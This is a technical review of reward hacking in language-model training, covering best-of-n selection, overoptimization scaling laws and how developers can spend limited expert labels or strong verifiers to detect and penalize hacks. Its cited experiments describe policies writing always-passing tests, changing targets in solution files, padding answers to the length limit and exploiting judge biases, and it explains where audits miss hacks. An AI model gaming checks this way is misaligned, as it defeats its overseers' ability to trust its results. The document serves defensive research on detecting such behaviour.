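The simplest way to optimize a proxy is *best-of-n* selection, which draws *n* outputs for one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. With equal variances and normal errors, the selected output has an average true quality of 0.73 when *n* is 4, 1.25 when *n* is 16, and 1.77 when *n* is 100. The average gap equals the average true quality in each case, so it grows as the outputs improve.

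Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe how narrowly this procedure uses the score. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs at score rank *u*, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The average quality of the winner is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du .$$

With 64 draws, about half the winners come from the top 1% of scores, so a fault confined to that 1% can spoil the selection while barely affecting the judge's average accuracy. The formula also shows that more draws can make the winner worse only if $Q$ falls over some range of scores, meaning that higher-scoring outputs there are worse on average than slightly lower-scoring ones.

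Reinforcement learning similarly shifts a model's outputs toward the highest-scoring ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the best policy for an objective that rewards a high score and penalizes departures from the starting policy. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the paper's formula implies that 63% of the trained policy's outputs come from the starting policy's top 10%. In the paper's calculations, quality collapsed under strong training when the judge reversed the order of only the top outputs. A judge that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible result. Outputs like the highest-scoring ones at one checkpoint may therefore become typical later in training.

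### Reading a top-score sample

A few labels are enough to find errors among the highest-scoring outputs. In the normal example, ten labels from the top 1% would estimate the gap of 1.9 to within about 0.5. Ten random labels would estimate the average gap of zero to within about 0.6, but wouldn't reveal that the judge is badly wrong about the outputs it scores highest.

Rare hacks that score highly are also easier to find among the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 exploits a fault in the judge and scores above every output that doesn't. These exploits make up 10% of the top 1%, so 20 labels from that slice have an 88% chance of including at least one, compared with 18% for 200 labels chosen at random from all outputs.

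To detect drift from the gap in the top slice, the developer has to compare it with the gap in the same slice at an earlier checkpoint. If the gap was 1.9 then and is 1.9 now, the top slice gives no evidence of drift. The developer also should not report 1.9 as the average gap, which is zero.

The two slices should contain the same share of outputs. With the same policy and judge, the gap would be 2.2 for the 20 highest-scoring answers in a pool of 10,000 but 2.7 for the top 20 of 100,000, because the top 20 of the larger pool are more extreme. A fixed score cutoff is also misleading. If the policy's true quality improves by one standard deviation and the judge's errors stay the same, more good outputs clear the cutoff and the gap above it shrinks from 1.9 to 1.4, which could hide real drift.

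Even gaps measured in equal top shares are not fully comparable between points in training. If training makes the outputs more alike, so that the standard deviation of true quality halves, the judge's errors have more effect on the ranking. The gap in the top 1% then rises from 1.9 to 2.4 in the original units, although the judge makes the same errors as before and the average gap is still zero. A change in the top slice is a reason to investigate, but the developer needs labels on randomly sampled outputs to find out whether the average gap has moved.

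When answers to different prompts are ranked together, answers to easy prompts can also take up many of the top places. Ranking answers within each prompt avoids this. In a run like DeepSeek's, where the policy generates 16 answers to each question, the highest-scoring answer in each group is already a best-of-16 sample.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In the normal case, true quality keeps rising with the score because very large errors are extremely rare. This changes if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that selecting on a high enough score then achieves nothing, under these conditions:

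- True quality *H* and error *X* are independent, and *H* has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*. For a large enough value, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than it is about twice the chance that a single error exceeds it. In other words, a huge total almost always comes from one huge error.
- High quality is much rarer than large error: for some $p>1$, the ratio $t^p\Pr(H>t)/\Pr(X>t)$ goes to zero as *t* grows.

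Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[H \mid H+X\ge t] = \mathbb{E}[H].$$

With normal errors, a very high score most likely comes from a mixture of good quality and an error that raises the score. With subexponential errors, it most likely comes from a single enormous error, which can happen to an output of any quality, so the outputs with the most extreme scores are no better on average than outputs picked at random.

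Suppose the judge is perfect except that 1 output in 1,000, regardless of quality, triggers a bug and receives an enormous bonus of random size. The winner of *n* draws is then the best output unless any of them triggers the bug. The winner's average quality rises from 1.74 for 16 draws to 2.27 for 100, then falls to 1.19 for 1,000 and almost zero for 5,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that, for best-of-n in general, finding a rare exploit depends on its base probability and the number of draws.

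Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite when the errors are independent but light-tailed enough and quality has no upper limit. True quality then grows without limit as the cutoff rises. Normal errors meet this condition, and exponential errors fall between the two cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that with exponential errors and quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, true quality reaches a plateau, and above a certain cutoff it is uncorrelated with the score. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, the correlation among the top scores can become negative even when the overall correlation is high. By the paper's rule of thumb, selecting less than the top 14% may be counterproductive even with an overall correlation of 0.99.

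Heavy tails also weaken the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty by producing outputs with extreme scores a tiny fraction of the time, and its true quality need not improve. If 1 output in 1,000 scores 100 points too high, the average score rises by 0.1, but most random samples of 200 outputs would not include any of the overscored ones. A sample of the highest-scoring outputs would include them. Limiting scores to a fixed range prevents this problem but creates ties among the highest scores.

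Real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open models looked mostly light-tailed, including on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Yet in training experiments with simulated gold, true quality falls after a certain point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that regressional Goodhart with normal noise cannot explain this fall, because true quality would then always rise with the score. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors are not independent of quality.

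### When the policy produces the error

Selection can fail even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Scores for outputs within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other scores are exact. A score of 5 is then nearly 5,000 times as likely to come from a middling output as from an excellent one. Average true quality cannot rise much above 1, however high the developer sets the cutoff.

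Gui and colleagues prove that selecting the highest-scoring output can give worse results than selecting at random if the judge's errors vary most for the worst outputs. Such a judge might grade competent answers consistently but give high scores to some kinds of nonsense.

The policy can also create errors during training, in ways that Manheim and Garrabrant's other categories describe. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and true quality no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better only up to a point, but a reward model may learn that longer is always better. In *causal* Goodhart, something changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with different goals exploits the measure.

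For an audit, it matters whether the judge's errors would recur. If a judge scores the same answer differently each time, some answers reach the top by chance. The policy can't learn to reproduce these random errors, so this part of the gap stays in the top slice. If the judge always overrates confident language, the policy can learn to use more of it, which spreads the error to ordinary outputs. A developer can separate the two kinds of error without new expert labels by having the judge score the top slice again. The policy could learn to exploit any gap that remains after the second scoring, since the part due to random noise will have disappeared.

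Selection causes harm more often in some tasks than in others. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose up to 75 actions at a time and chose among them with a simulator to which they had added errors. Selection helped on average across 60 simulated tasks, where going from 1 to 75 proposals raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free simulator. But when the robot had to place a frying pan, going from 5 to 75 proposals raised the predicted reward from 0.12 to 0.20, while the true reward of the chosen actions fell from 0.004 to slightly below zero. In a test that always rejected actions the simulator predicted to be unsafe, the simulator wrongly predicted that some unsafe actions were safe, and the number of these chosen rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with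 75.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all of them in code generation. In one of these six, picking the top-scoring answer from two samples worked best, and accuracy was 5.9 points lower when picking from 32. Labels on the top-scoring answers predicted well where fewer samples would help, but the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this about as well. Labeling top-scoring answers may therefore add little when a developer is choosing among reward models. The policies that produced these answers had not been trained against the reward models, so the results don't show how common such failures become during training.

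### What a top-score audit misses

Some hacks earn ordinary scores. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, looked for cheating by reviewing runs with unusually high scores. It reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that manually inspecting other runs turned up far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed. Failed attempts matter because they show which hacks a later checkpoint may succeed at. Reviewing only the top scores can also miss terrible answers that a hack lifts to a middling score and good answers that the judge underrates.

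Auditing the top-scoring outputs also requires scores that differ. METR could not use its method on another set of tasks, where no score could exceed 1 and many tasks were graded pass or fail. Instead, it had a second model flag suspicious runs and then reviewed a small set by hand. Rubrics can cause the same problem, since excellent and very good answers may both satisfy every item.

Suppose a judge gives full marks to 60% of answers, including the 1 in 1,000 of all answers that exploit it. Exploits then make up 1 in 600 of the top-scoring answers. If experts label 40 of these tied answers at random, they have about a 6% chance of seeing an exploit. The chance would be 99% if the exploits all scored in a distinct top 1% and the labels were drawn from there. As training pushes more answers to full marks, an audit of the top scores becomes a random sample of passing answers. When scores are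 only pass or fail, the developer needs another way to choose which answers to label. One experiment on limited checking budgets found that it was better to check groups with few passes.

### Splitting the labels

A developer with 200 labels could spend 160 on a random sample of all outputs and 40 on the top-scoring 1%. The random sample alone measures the average gap almost as precisely as 200 random labels would. It can also catch outputs that exploit the proxy but get ordinary scores, and good answers that the proxy underrates, though it will usually miss rare cases of either. To combine the two samples into one estimate, the developer has to weight each label to account for its chance of selection.

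The 40 labels on top-scoring outputs are for early warning. If experts would accept 90% of the top slice at checkpoint 5 but only 60% at checkpoint 10, comparing 40 labels from each checkpoint has nearly a 90% chance of detecting the drop. The same drop lowers the pass rate over all outputs by 0.3 percentage points, and detecting that with random samples would take over 400,000 labels at each checkpoint.

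If the top slice gets worse while the random sample stays the same, the developer should score the slice again and look for what the rejected answers have in common. If they share a feature that the judge reliably overrates, the developer can correct the judge before that feature becomes typical of the policy's outputs.

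## Training experiments in which the true score is known throughout

Whether a spot check catches the gap between proxy and true quality in time depends on how fast the gap opens during training. In some experiments, a stronger automatic grader stands in for the human experts and can score thousands of outputs at every checkpoint, while the policy trains only on the proxy. Since both scores are known throughout training, researchers can work out afterwards what a check with 200 labels would have shown.

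### The original experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the design in 2022 with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold grader, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers from the policy and always labeled the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a language model against each one.

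They measured how far optimization had moved the policy by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the trained policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output is than under the original policy. It is zero for an unchanged policy. Best-of-n selection makes an output that scores higher than a fraction *u* of the original policy's outputs about $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. This gives a KL of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

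With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance, the change in average gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here *α* mostly sets how fast quality rises at first, and *β* how soon it starts to fall. Each method has its own values for both. The researchers chose these formulas because they fit the data, not because a theory predicted them. But the best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to *n* = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for the true score.

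The gold score changes little near its peak, so a developer who waits for expert ratings to fall in spot checks will usually react later than one who watches the gap between proxy and gold. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and at *x* times that distance the gold gain is $x(1-\ln x)$ times its maximum. A policy that has gone 20% too far has lost only 2% of the gain, one that has gone 50% too far has lost 11%, and one at twice the distance has lost 39%. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to *d*, so around the peak the gap widens about as fast as the proxy rises.

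These curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores of individual answers fluctuate. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge. Out of 100, it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which scored well on both.

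Larger reward models delayed the downturn. In reinforcement learning, *β* shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, while *α* stayed about the same. A small change in *β* can move the peak a long way. If *α*/*β* rises from 3 to 4, the distance to the peak is multiplied by 2.7. More preference data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance, so it acted like early stopping.

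Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of the amount of preference data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold gain grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory also implies that the KL up to which further optimization helps grows with that logarithm, so doubling the data raises it by only about 0.7. They tested this on best-of-n and on a reweighting of sampled answers, not on a policy in training.

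### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new preferences during the run and retrain the reward model on them. The 2022 paper calculates what this should gain. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, and every new reward model has the same *α* and *β*, the total is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

At the distance where a single round would peak, this equals $1+\ln k$ times the single-round gain, or 69% more for two rounds. The formula must fail for large *k*, because the gain would grow without limit.

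Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to provide the true score. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked best. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, versions that restarted each round from the initial policy kept gold scores above zero even past that point, however they combined the preference data.

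The simulated gold standard graded answers to 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps, or 20 times per round. A spot check of 200 answers at the same points would have needed a tenth of the grading. The timing of the repair mattered as much as detecting the problem. When Wolf and colleagues continued each round from the previous round's policy, an overoptimized policy often failed to recover even with a new reward model. Restarting every round from the initial policy was the most reliable choice. A developer who checks late may therefore have to return to an earlier checkpoint as well as repair the reward model, which is possible only if that checkpoint still exists.

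Average scores also did not fully show the mismatch between the distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions first moved closer together and then apart again at high KL.

### A widening gap and a small fall in quality

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini judged each answer against a list of criteria for that question, and the score was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions, and its grades served as simulated gold, a stand-in for the true score. Claude cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which made it too expensive to grade every training answer.

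In the medical run with the largest model, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's score on the same questions rose to 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

Suppose experts had instead passed or failed each answer, with pass rates equal to these gold scores. With 200 labels at the peak and 200 late in the run, the estimate of the 3-point fall would have had a margin of error of about ±9 points. The difference would have been statistically significant only about 10% of the time, and the later sample would have had a higher pass rate than the earlier one about a quarter of the time. Detecting the fall 80% of the time would have taken about 3,600 labels at each checkpoint.

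With the same 400 labels, the developer would have had about a 90% chance of detecting the 15-point widening of the gap by comparing the experts' pass rate with the training judge's average over a large pool. These estimates are cautious, because shares of a rubric vary less than pass-or-fail verdicts. The gap is easier to detect because the proxy rose so much and its average is known almost exactly. The labels provide evidence that quality did not rise with the proxy. That would be enough reason to stop and look at the outputs, but the developer couldn't yet say that the policy had got worse.

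Detection would still have been slow. If the gap grew steadily from 29 points at step 240 to 44 at step 600, it would have taken about 215 steps to grow by the 9 points needed for an even chance of detection. The delay would have done little harm in this run because gold fell so slowly. In the science run, gold fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600, and collecting 200 labels at each of those steps would have detected the fall 99% of the time. By the end of that run, every answer hit the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. An expert would probably notice these problems after reading a handful of answers.

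The remedy that gives the paper its name removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy cannot rely on any one criterion. With about half of each rubric removed, the average gold score late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science, and 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine. Two hundred labels per run would have confirmed the science gain only about 29% of the time. The medicine gain may not be due to the remedy, because two runs of a 4-billion-parameter model with identical settings differed by more than that, averaging 23.1% and 26.2%. Checks on one run can show that quality changed during that run, but judging a remedy also requires repeated runs.

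### Judges that pick the better story

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trained policies to write short stories, using a judge model that picked the better of two drafts. The gold evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, rated the policy every 10 steps on the Elo scale, where a difference in ratings corresponds to an expected win rate.

In the run whose gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 502 at step 460, a story from step 320 would beat one from step 460 in about 85% of gold comparisons. If experts preferred the earlier story at the same rate, 20 side-by-side comparisons would have a 93% chance of showing a significant preference for the earlier checkpoint. This small sample is enough because the decline was large. Comparing old and new outputs directly also avoids the problem of raters becoming stricter between checks.

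A single checkpoint can be misleading, however. At step 450, the policy trained with this judge had a gold rating of 577, against 414 for a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge. Ten steps later, the first policy had fallen to 502 and the second had risen to 542. Spreading the sample over several neighboring checkpoints would smooth out such jumps.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories was also a poor predictor of how well it would train a policy. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with gold more often on stories written by people than judges that answered immediately, but the immediate judges produced policies with a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

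Larger policies may exploit a judge sooner. With the same reasoning judge, the true score peaked around step 320 for a policy with 4 billion parameters and around step 130 for one with 8 billion. In the 2022 experiment, however, the true scores of the two policies peaked at almost the same KL. The studies used different training methods and judges, and neither compared more than a few policy sizes, so the question remains open.

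### A small sample from a legal run

In most of these experiments, the true score was computed for many more outputs than experts could grade. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a small sample of 84 held-out questions. They trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions but based the reward only on citations, legal terms and length. The true score came from the benchmark's answer key. Early in the 476-step run, the model answered 42 of the 84 questions correctly at step 15 (accuracy 0.500), 37 at step 30 (0.440) and 28 at step 45 (0.333).

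The first fall, from 42 to 37, could easily be chance (*p* = 0.44). For the whole fall from 42 to 28, the pooled proportion is 70/168, or 0.417, and the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{0.500-0.333}{\sqrt{0.417\times0.583\times(1/84+1/84)}}\approx 2.19,$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.03, or about 0.04 with a correction for small samples. As a single comparison planned in advance, it exceeds chance at the usual 5% level. But three checkpoints allow three comparisons, and the Bonferroni threshold of 1.7% would not have raised an alarm.

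The test treats the two samples as independent, although the questions were the same. A paired test would require the number of answers that changed in each direction, which can't be worked out from the totals. Its *p*-value would be between about 0.0001, if no answer changed from wrong to right, and about 0.09, if as many as possible did.

So 84 labels gave a real but inconclusive warning after less than a tenth of the run. The decline soon became unmistakable. On a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 before training to 0.072 after it, a drop that 30 labels from each end of the run would almost certainly have revealed.

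The immediate cause could be found without experts. The reward kept rising with length past the 256-token limit, so responses filled the available space and were cut off before the required final line. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, which a program can measure at every step. The trained model was right on 66% of the questions it answered, though it answered only about 35. Simple automated checks for missing or cut-off answers should therefore run before any expert reads a sample.

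### How far apart to space the checks

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise. They counted hacking as having started once the gap between proxy and true scores and the use of the favored feature had both passed set thresholds. Models exploited a bias soonest when the favored feature happened to go with good answers early in training. Hacking tended to start much later when good answers were less likely than bad ones to show the feature.

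In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the share of solutions that passed the proxy rose to 0.86, while the share that passed the gold test peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. Before open hacking became common, the policy went through a phase of honest attempts that satisfied the proxy but only part of the gold test. A check for deliberate exploits alone would have missed the start of the decline.

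| Experiment | Sign of drift | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and Shenk, legal questions | accuracy down by a third | 45 of 476 |
| Wang and colleagues, added biases | start of hacking | 68 to 478, and never in two of eight settings |
| *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* | gold peak | about 100 |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reasoning judge | gold peak | about 130 (8B policy), 320 (4B policy) |
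| Yang and colleagues, largest model | gold peak | about 200 (science), 240 (medicine) |

Twenty evenly spaced checks in a run of 10,400 steps, the length of DeepSeek's, would be 520 steps apart, so every turn in the table would fit between two checks. Wang and colleagues found that in nearly all the runs where hacking occurred, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of first appearing.

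The same number of training steps can produce different amounts of hacking in different runs, though. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and measured when hacks reached half of all rollouts. The learning rate, the number of rollouts per prompt and the order of the prompts all affected the timing, and a policy that hacked more before training did not always reach that point sooner. Even with the same recipe, the median of five full runs differed from the median of five others by 24% on average. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model missed by only 11%, so it could help a developer plan the first checks. Those checks should start well before the predicted point, especially because half of all rollouts would already be hacks by then.

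KL is also an unreliable basis for spacing checks. The 2022 paper found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and warned that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behavior while adding little KL. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. This favors spacing checks by how much the proxy score has risen. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* did this by picking a new checkpoint for every gain of at least 0.05 in reward. The rule works only if the developer saves checkpoints often enough to catch each gain.

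Triggering checks by gains in the proxy also fails when the proxy levels off. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, the training reward averaged 98% over steps 400 to 600. It had almost no room for further gains that would trigger a check, while the gold score stayed below its peak. The developer should therefore also set a maximum number of steps between checks. In runs like those in the table, even 100 steps would be a long interval.

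Frequent small samples are useful if the developer compares each check with an early checkpoint or accumulates evidence across checks. Closer spacing doesn't help if the developer compares each check only with the one before. Twenty checks in the 600-step medical run would be 30 steps apart, and at a steady pace the gap would have widened by only about 1.25 points from one check to the next. That is far below the margin of error with 200 labels per check.

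### Where simulated gold differs from experts

These estimates of detection are probably optimistic, because simulated gold scores are more consistent than human grades. In the 2022 experiment, the same answer got the same score every time. Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed a third of the preference labels, and the square-root-logarithmic curve still fitted well. But that noise affected the labels used to train the proxy, not the grades used to measure the gap. Human errors, unlike this noise, are also partly systematic.

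Faults are harder to correct for when the proxy and the check share them. The proxies in the 2022 experiment were trained on gold's labels, so comparing them with gold could not reveal any mistake they had learned from it. Similarly, a check that uses the same rubric as the proxy cannot reveal what the rubric omits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, so a check with the rubric would have shown progress, even though judges without it preferred the original model.

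Training can also lead the policy to produce outputs that the gold grader scores incorrectly. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold grader could not make its scores fall while the proxy's rose. But a bias that changes with the outputs could, and their design does not rule this out.

The story-writing experiment gives reason to worry about the gold ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began with the same line. When another model compared the best checkpoints trained with each kind of judge, it preferred the policy trained with the quick-answering judge in 42 of 80 cases, compared with the roughly 60 expected from the gold ratings taken at face value. That model came from the same family as the gold judge, so the comparison does not show which of them was right, but it does show that the size of a gap can depend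 heavily on which judge is used as the expert.

The legal run avoids these problems because its questions have an answer key, but developers need experts mainly for tasks that have none. The 2022 paper also warns that the curves might break down for more capable policies that could deliberately manipulate a grader, which its own models were too weak to do.

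## Experiments that spend a limited checking budget during training

In most of the experiments so far, the trusted grader only recorded how training changed the policy. A developer who pays for trusted verdicts will also want to use them to steer the run. Li, Wang and colleagues tested how to do this in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), using coding tasks where the trusted check is a program. They trained two small models against a *weak verifier*, a cheap test that the policy can fool. At each step they could also run a *strong verifier*, which they treated as reliable, on a fraction of the answers that passed the weak one.

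One environment uses programming problems from the website LeetCode. The weak verifier accepts a test function that the answer supplies, so the policy can pass by writing tests that always succeed. The other environment, Countdown-Code, asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and the policy can pass by changing the target in its own solution file. Each run lasted 40 steps and started from a checkpoint at which about a quarter of the answers were hacks.

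### Where an uncaught hack gains most

As in DeepSeek's run, the update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the others for the same prompt. This relative value is the answer's *advantage*. If *k* of *K* answers pass and the others all get the same lower reward, each passing answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}} .$$

With 16 answers per prompt, a hack has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only answer that passes, 1.68 if it is one of 4, 0.56 if it is one of 12, and 0 if all 16 pass. An uncaught hack is therefore reinforced nearly seven times as strongly when it passes alone as when 11 other answers also pass.

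The penalty for a caught hack matters as well. On LeetCode, a passing answer earned 3.5 and a failing answer that compiled earned 0.5. If a group contains four uncaught hacks and twelve such failures, the average reward is 1.25, so the hacks are 2.25 above it and the failures 0.75 below. If the strong verifier catches all four hacks and the developer gives them 0.5, like any other failure, all 16 rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the policy. Li and colleagues gave caught hacks −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. The average becomes −0.25, with the hacks 2.25 below it and the failures 0.75 above, so the update pushes against the hacks as hard as it would have pushed toward them if they had gone uncaught. In general, if a pass earns $a$ and an ordinary failure earns $b$, this penalty is $2b-a$.

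### Checking the groups with the fewest passes first

These two observations lead to a rule. At each step, the strong verifier checks every answer that passed the weak verifier in the group with the fewest passes, then in the group with the next fewest, and so on until a set share of all passing answers has been checked. Li and colleagues prove that this order removes the most push toward hacks among rules that pick whole groups by their number of passes and apply a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a check is worth no more in a group with many passes than in a group with few. This assumption can fail if hacks are concentrated in groups where most answers pass.

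The table shows the results on LeetCode with the −2.5 penalty. Late hacking is the share of answers in the last ten steps that were hacks. Each design had three runs, except the one without checks, which had one.

| Passing answers checked | Late hacking | Checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| A third, fewest passes first | at most 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |
| A third, whole groups in random order | 36–52% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
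| A third, single answers at random | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| All | 0% | all passing answers |
| None | 53% | 0 |

Checking the groups with the fewest passes first nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps. It also used about half as many checks as the random designs, because the budget was a share of passing answers and fewer answers passed once hacking fell. In a single run on Countdown-Code, random group order again failed, with 50% late hacking compared with 0.1% for checking the groups with the fewest passes first.

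The rule found only somewhat more hacks per check than random group order. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of its checks caught a hack, compared with 44% to 46% for random order. Its larger advantage was probably that it applied penalties where uncaught hacks would have gained most.

Neither the checking order nor the penalty was enough on its own. When caught hacks received the same reward as ordinary failures, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left late hacking at 46%, about the same as checking eight random groups. Even checking every passing answer left late hacking between 1% and 21% across three runs. A developer who only marks caught hacks as wrong may therefore see hacking continue even if every verdict is correct.

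The hack rate also understated how often the model supplied its own tests. With random group order, 84% to 95% of answers late in training did so. Many of these answers also solved the problem, so they passed the strong verifier and kept their full reward. For the same reason, they would not show up in a proxy–gold gap.

The rule needs a minimum budget. It succeeded in two runs that checked a fifth of passing answers and failed in two that checked a tenth, with 40% and 45% late hacking. Timing may matter too. The successful runs with a budget of a fifth started from step 80 of an earlier run, but in a single pilot run that started from step 120, the same rule and budget left 31% late hacking. A plausible explanation is that the rule reaches groups with at least 12 passes last, and in runs where hacking spread, those groups' share of hacks rose from about half to over 80%.

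Li and colleagues could usually predict whether a design would work by calculating its total push toward hacks at the starting checkpoint. The sign of the result matched the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of 16 predictions made in advance. The size of the push was less informative, and a more elaborate rule that looked better by this measure ended with more hacking than the simple one. The calculation also used groups of answers to about 1,000 prompts with known strong verdicts, which a developer who relies on experts would rarely have.

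### Why unbiased corrections cost accuracy

Checking answers at random and weighting each correction by the inverse of the answer's chance of selection gives the right correction on average. On Countdown-Code, where 28% of passing answers were checked, this weighting multiplied each correction by about 3.6, so a caught hack received a reward of −5.94 instead of −0.8. The method brought late hacking below 1% in all three runs, but it lowered the solve rate on new problems by 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points compared with the fewest-passes rule. Another unbiased method, which checks random whole groups and corrects their advantages directly, lowered the solve rate by 8.0 to 11.5 points.

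The loss did not come from what these methods estimate. Both aim to reproduce, on average, the update from checking every passing answer, and models trained with that full check ended within about two points of the fewest-passes rule. The difference was noise. If a group has a 28% chance of a check, its correction is 3.6 times too large 28% of the time and missing the rest of the time. The standard deviation of this correction is

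$$\sqrt{0.72/0.28}\approx 1.6$$

times the size of the correction itself. In a measurement, such errors average out over many labels. In training, each noisy update changes the policy that writes the next answers, so an error can persist. The fewest-passes rule accepts a bias, since hacks in groups with many passes escape punishment, and gets a steadier update in return.

Li and colleagues have not identified which part of the noise causes the harm. In one run they kept the direct correction but checked groups more often when they had few passes, and this recovered 6.8 points. They set the checking rates using strong verdicts on 5,250 answers, which did not count toward the run's budget of about 1,500. On LeetCode the direct correction caused no detectable loss of accuracy, but accuracy there barely changed even when hacking was widespread, so a loss could easily have gone undetected.

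Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek does, causes a further problem for large random penalties. Suppose a Countdown-Code group has four hacks and four failures, and a check catches one hack. The −5.94 penalty widens the spread of rewards so much that the caught hack's advantage is only −2.42. The three uncaught hacks get +0.59 and the failures +0.17, so training still reinforces the uncaught hacks. Late hacking was 19% in a run with this division and below 1% in the runs without it.

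### Finding the step at which hacking began

If a late check reveals hacking, the developer needs to know which saved checkpoints predate the hacking. Wang and colleagues, who added known biases to a judge, also built a language-model agent that searches the records of a finished run. The agent is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the true scores. It compares early answers with late ones to guess what shortcut the policy has learned. It then measures how common the shortcut is at a few widely spaced steps, and samples more steps where it becomes common.

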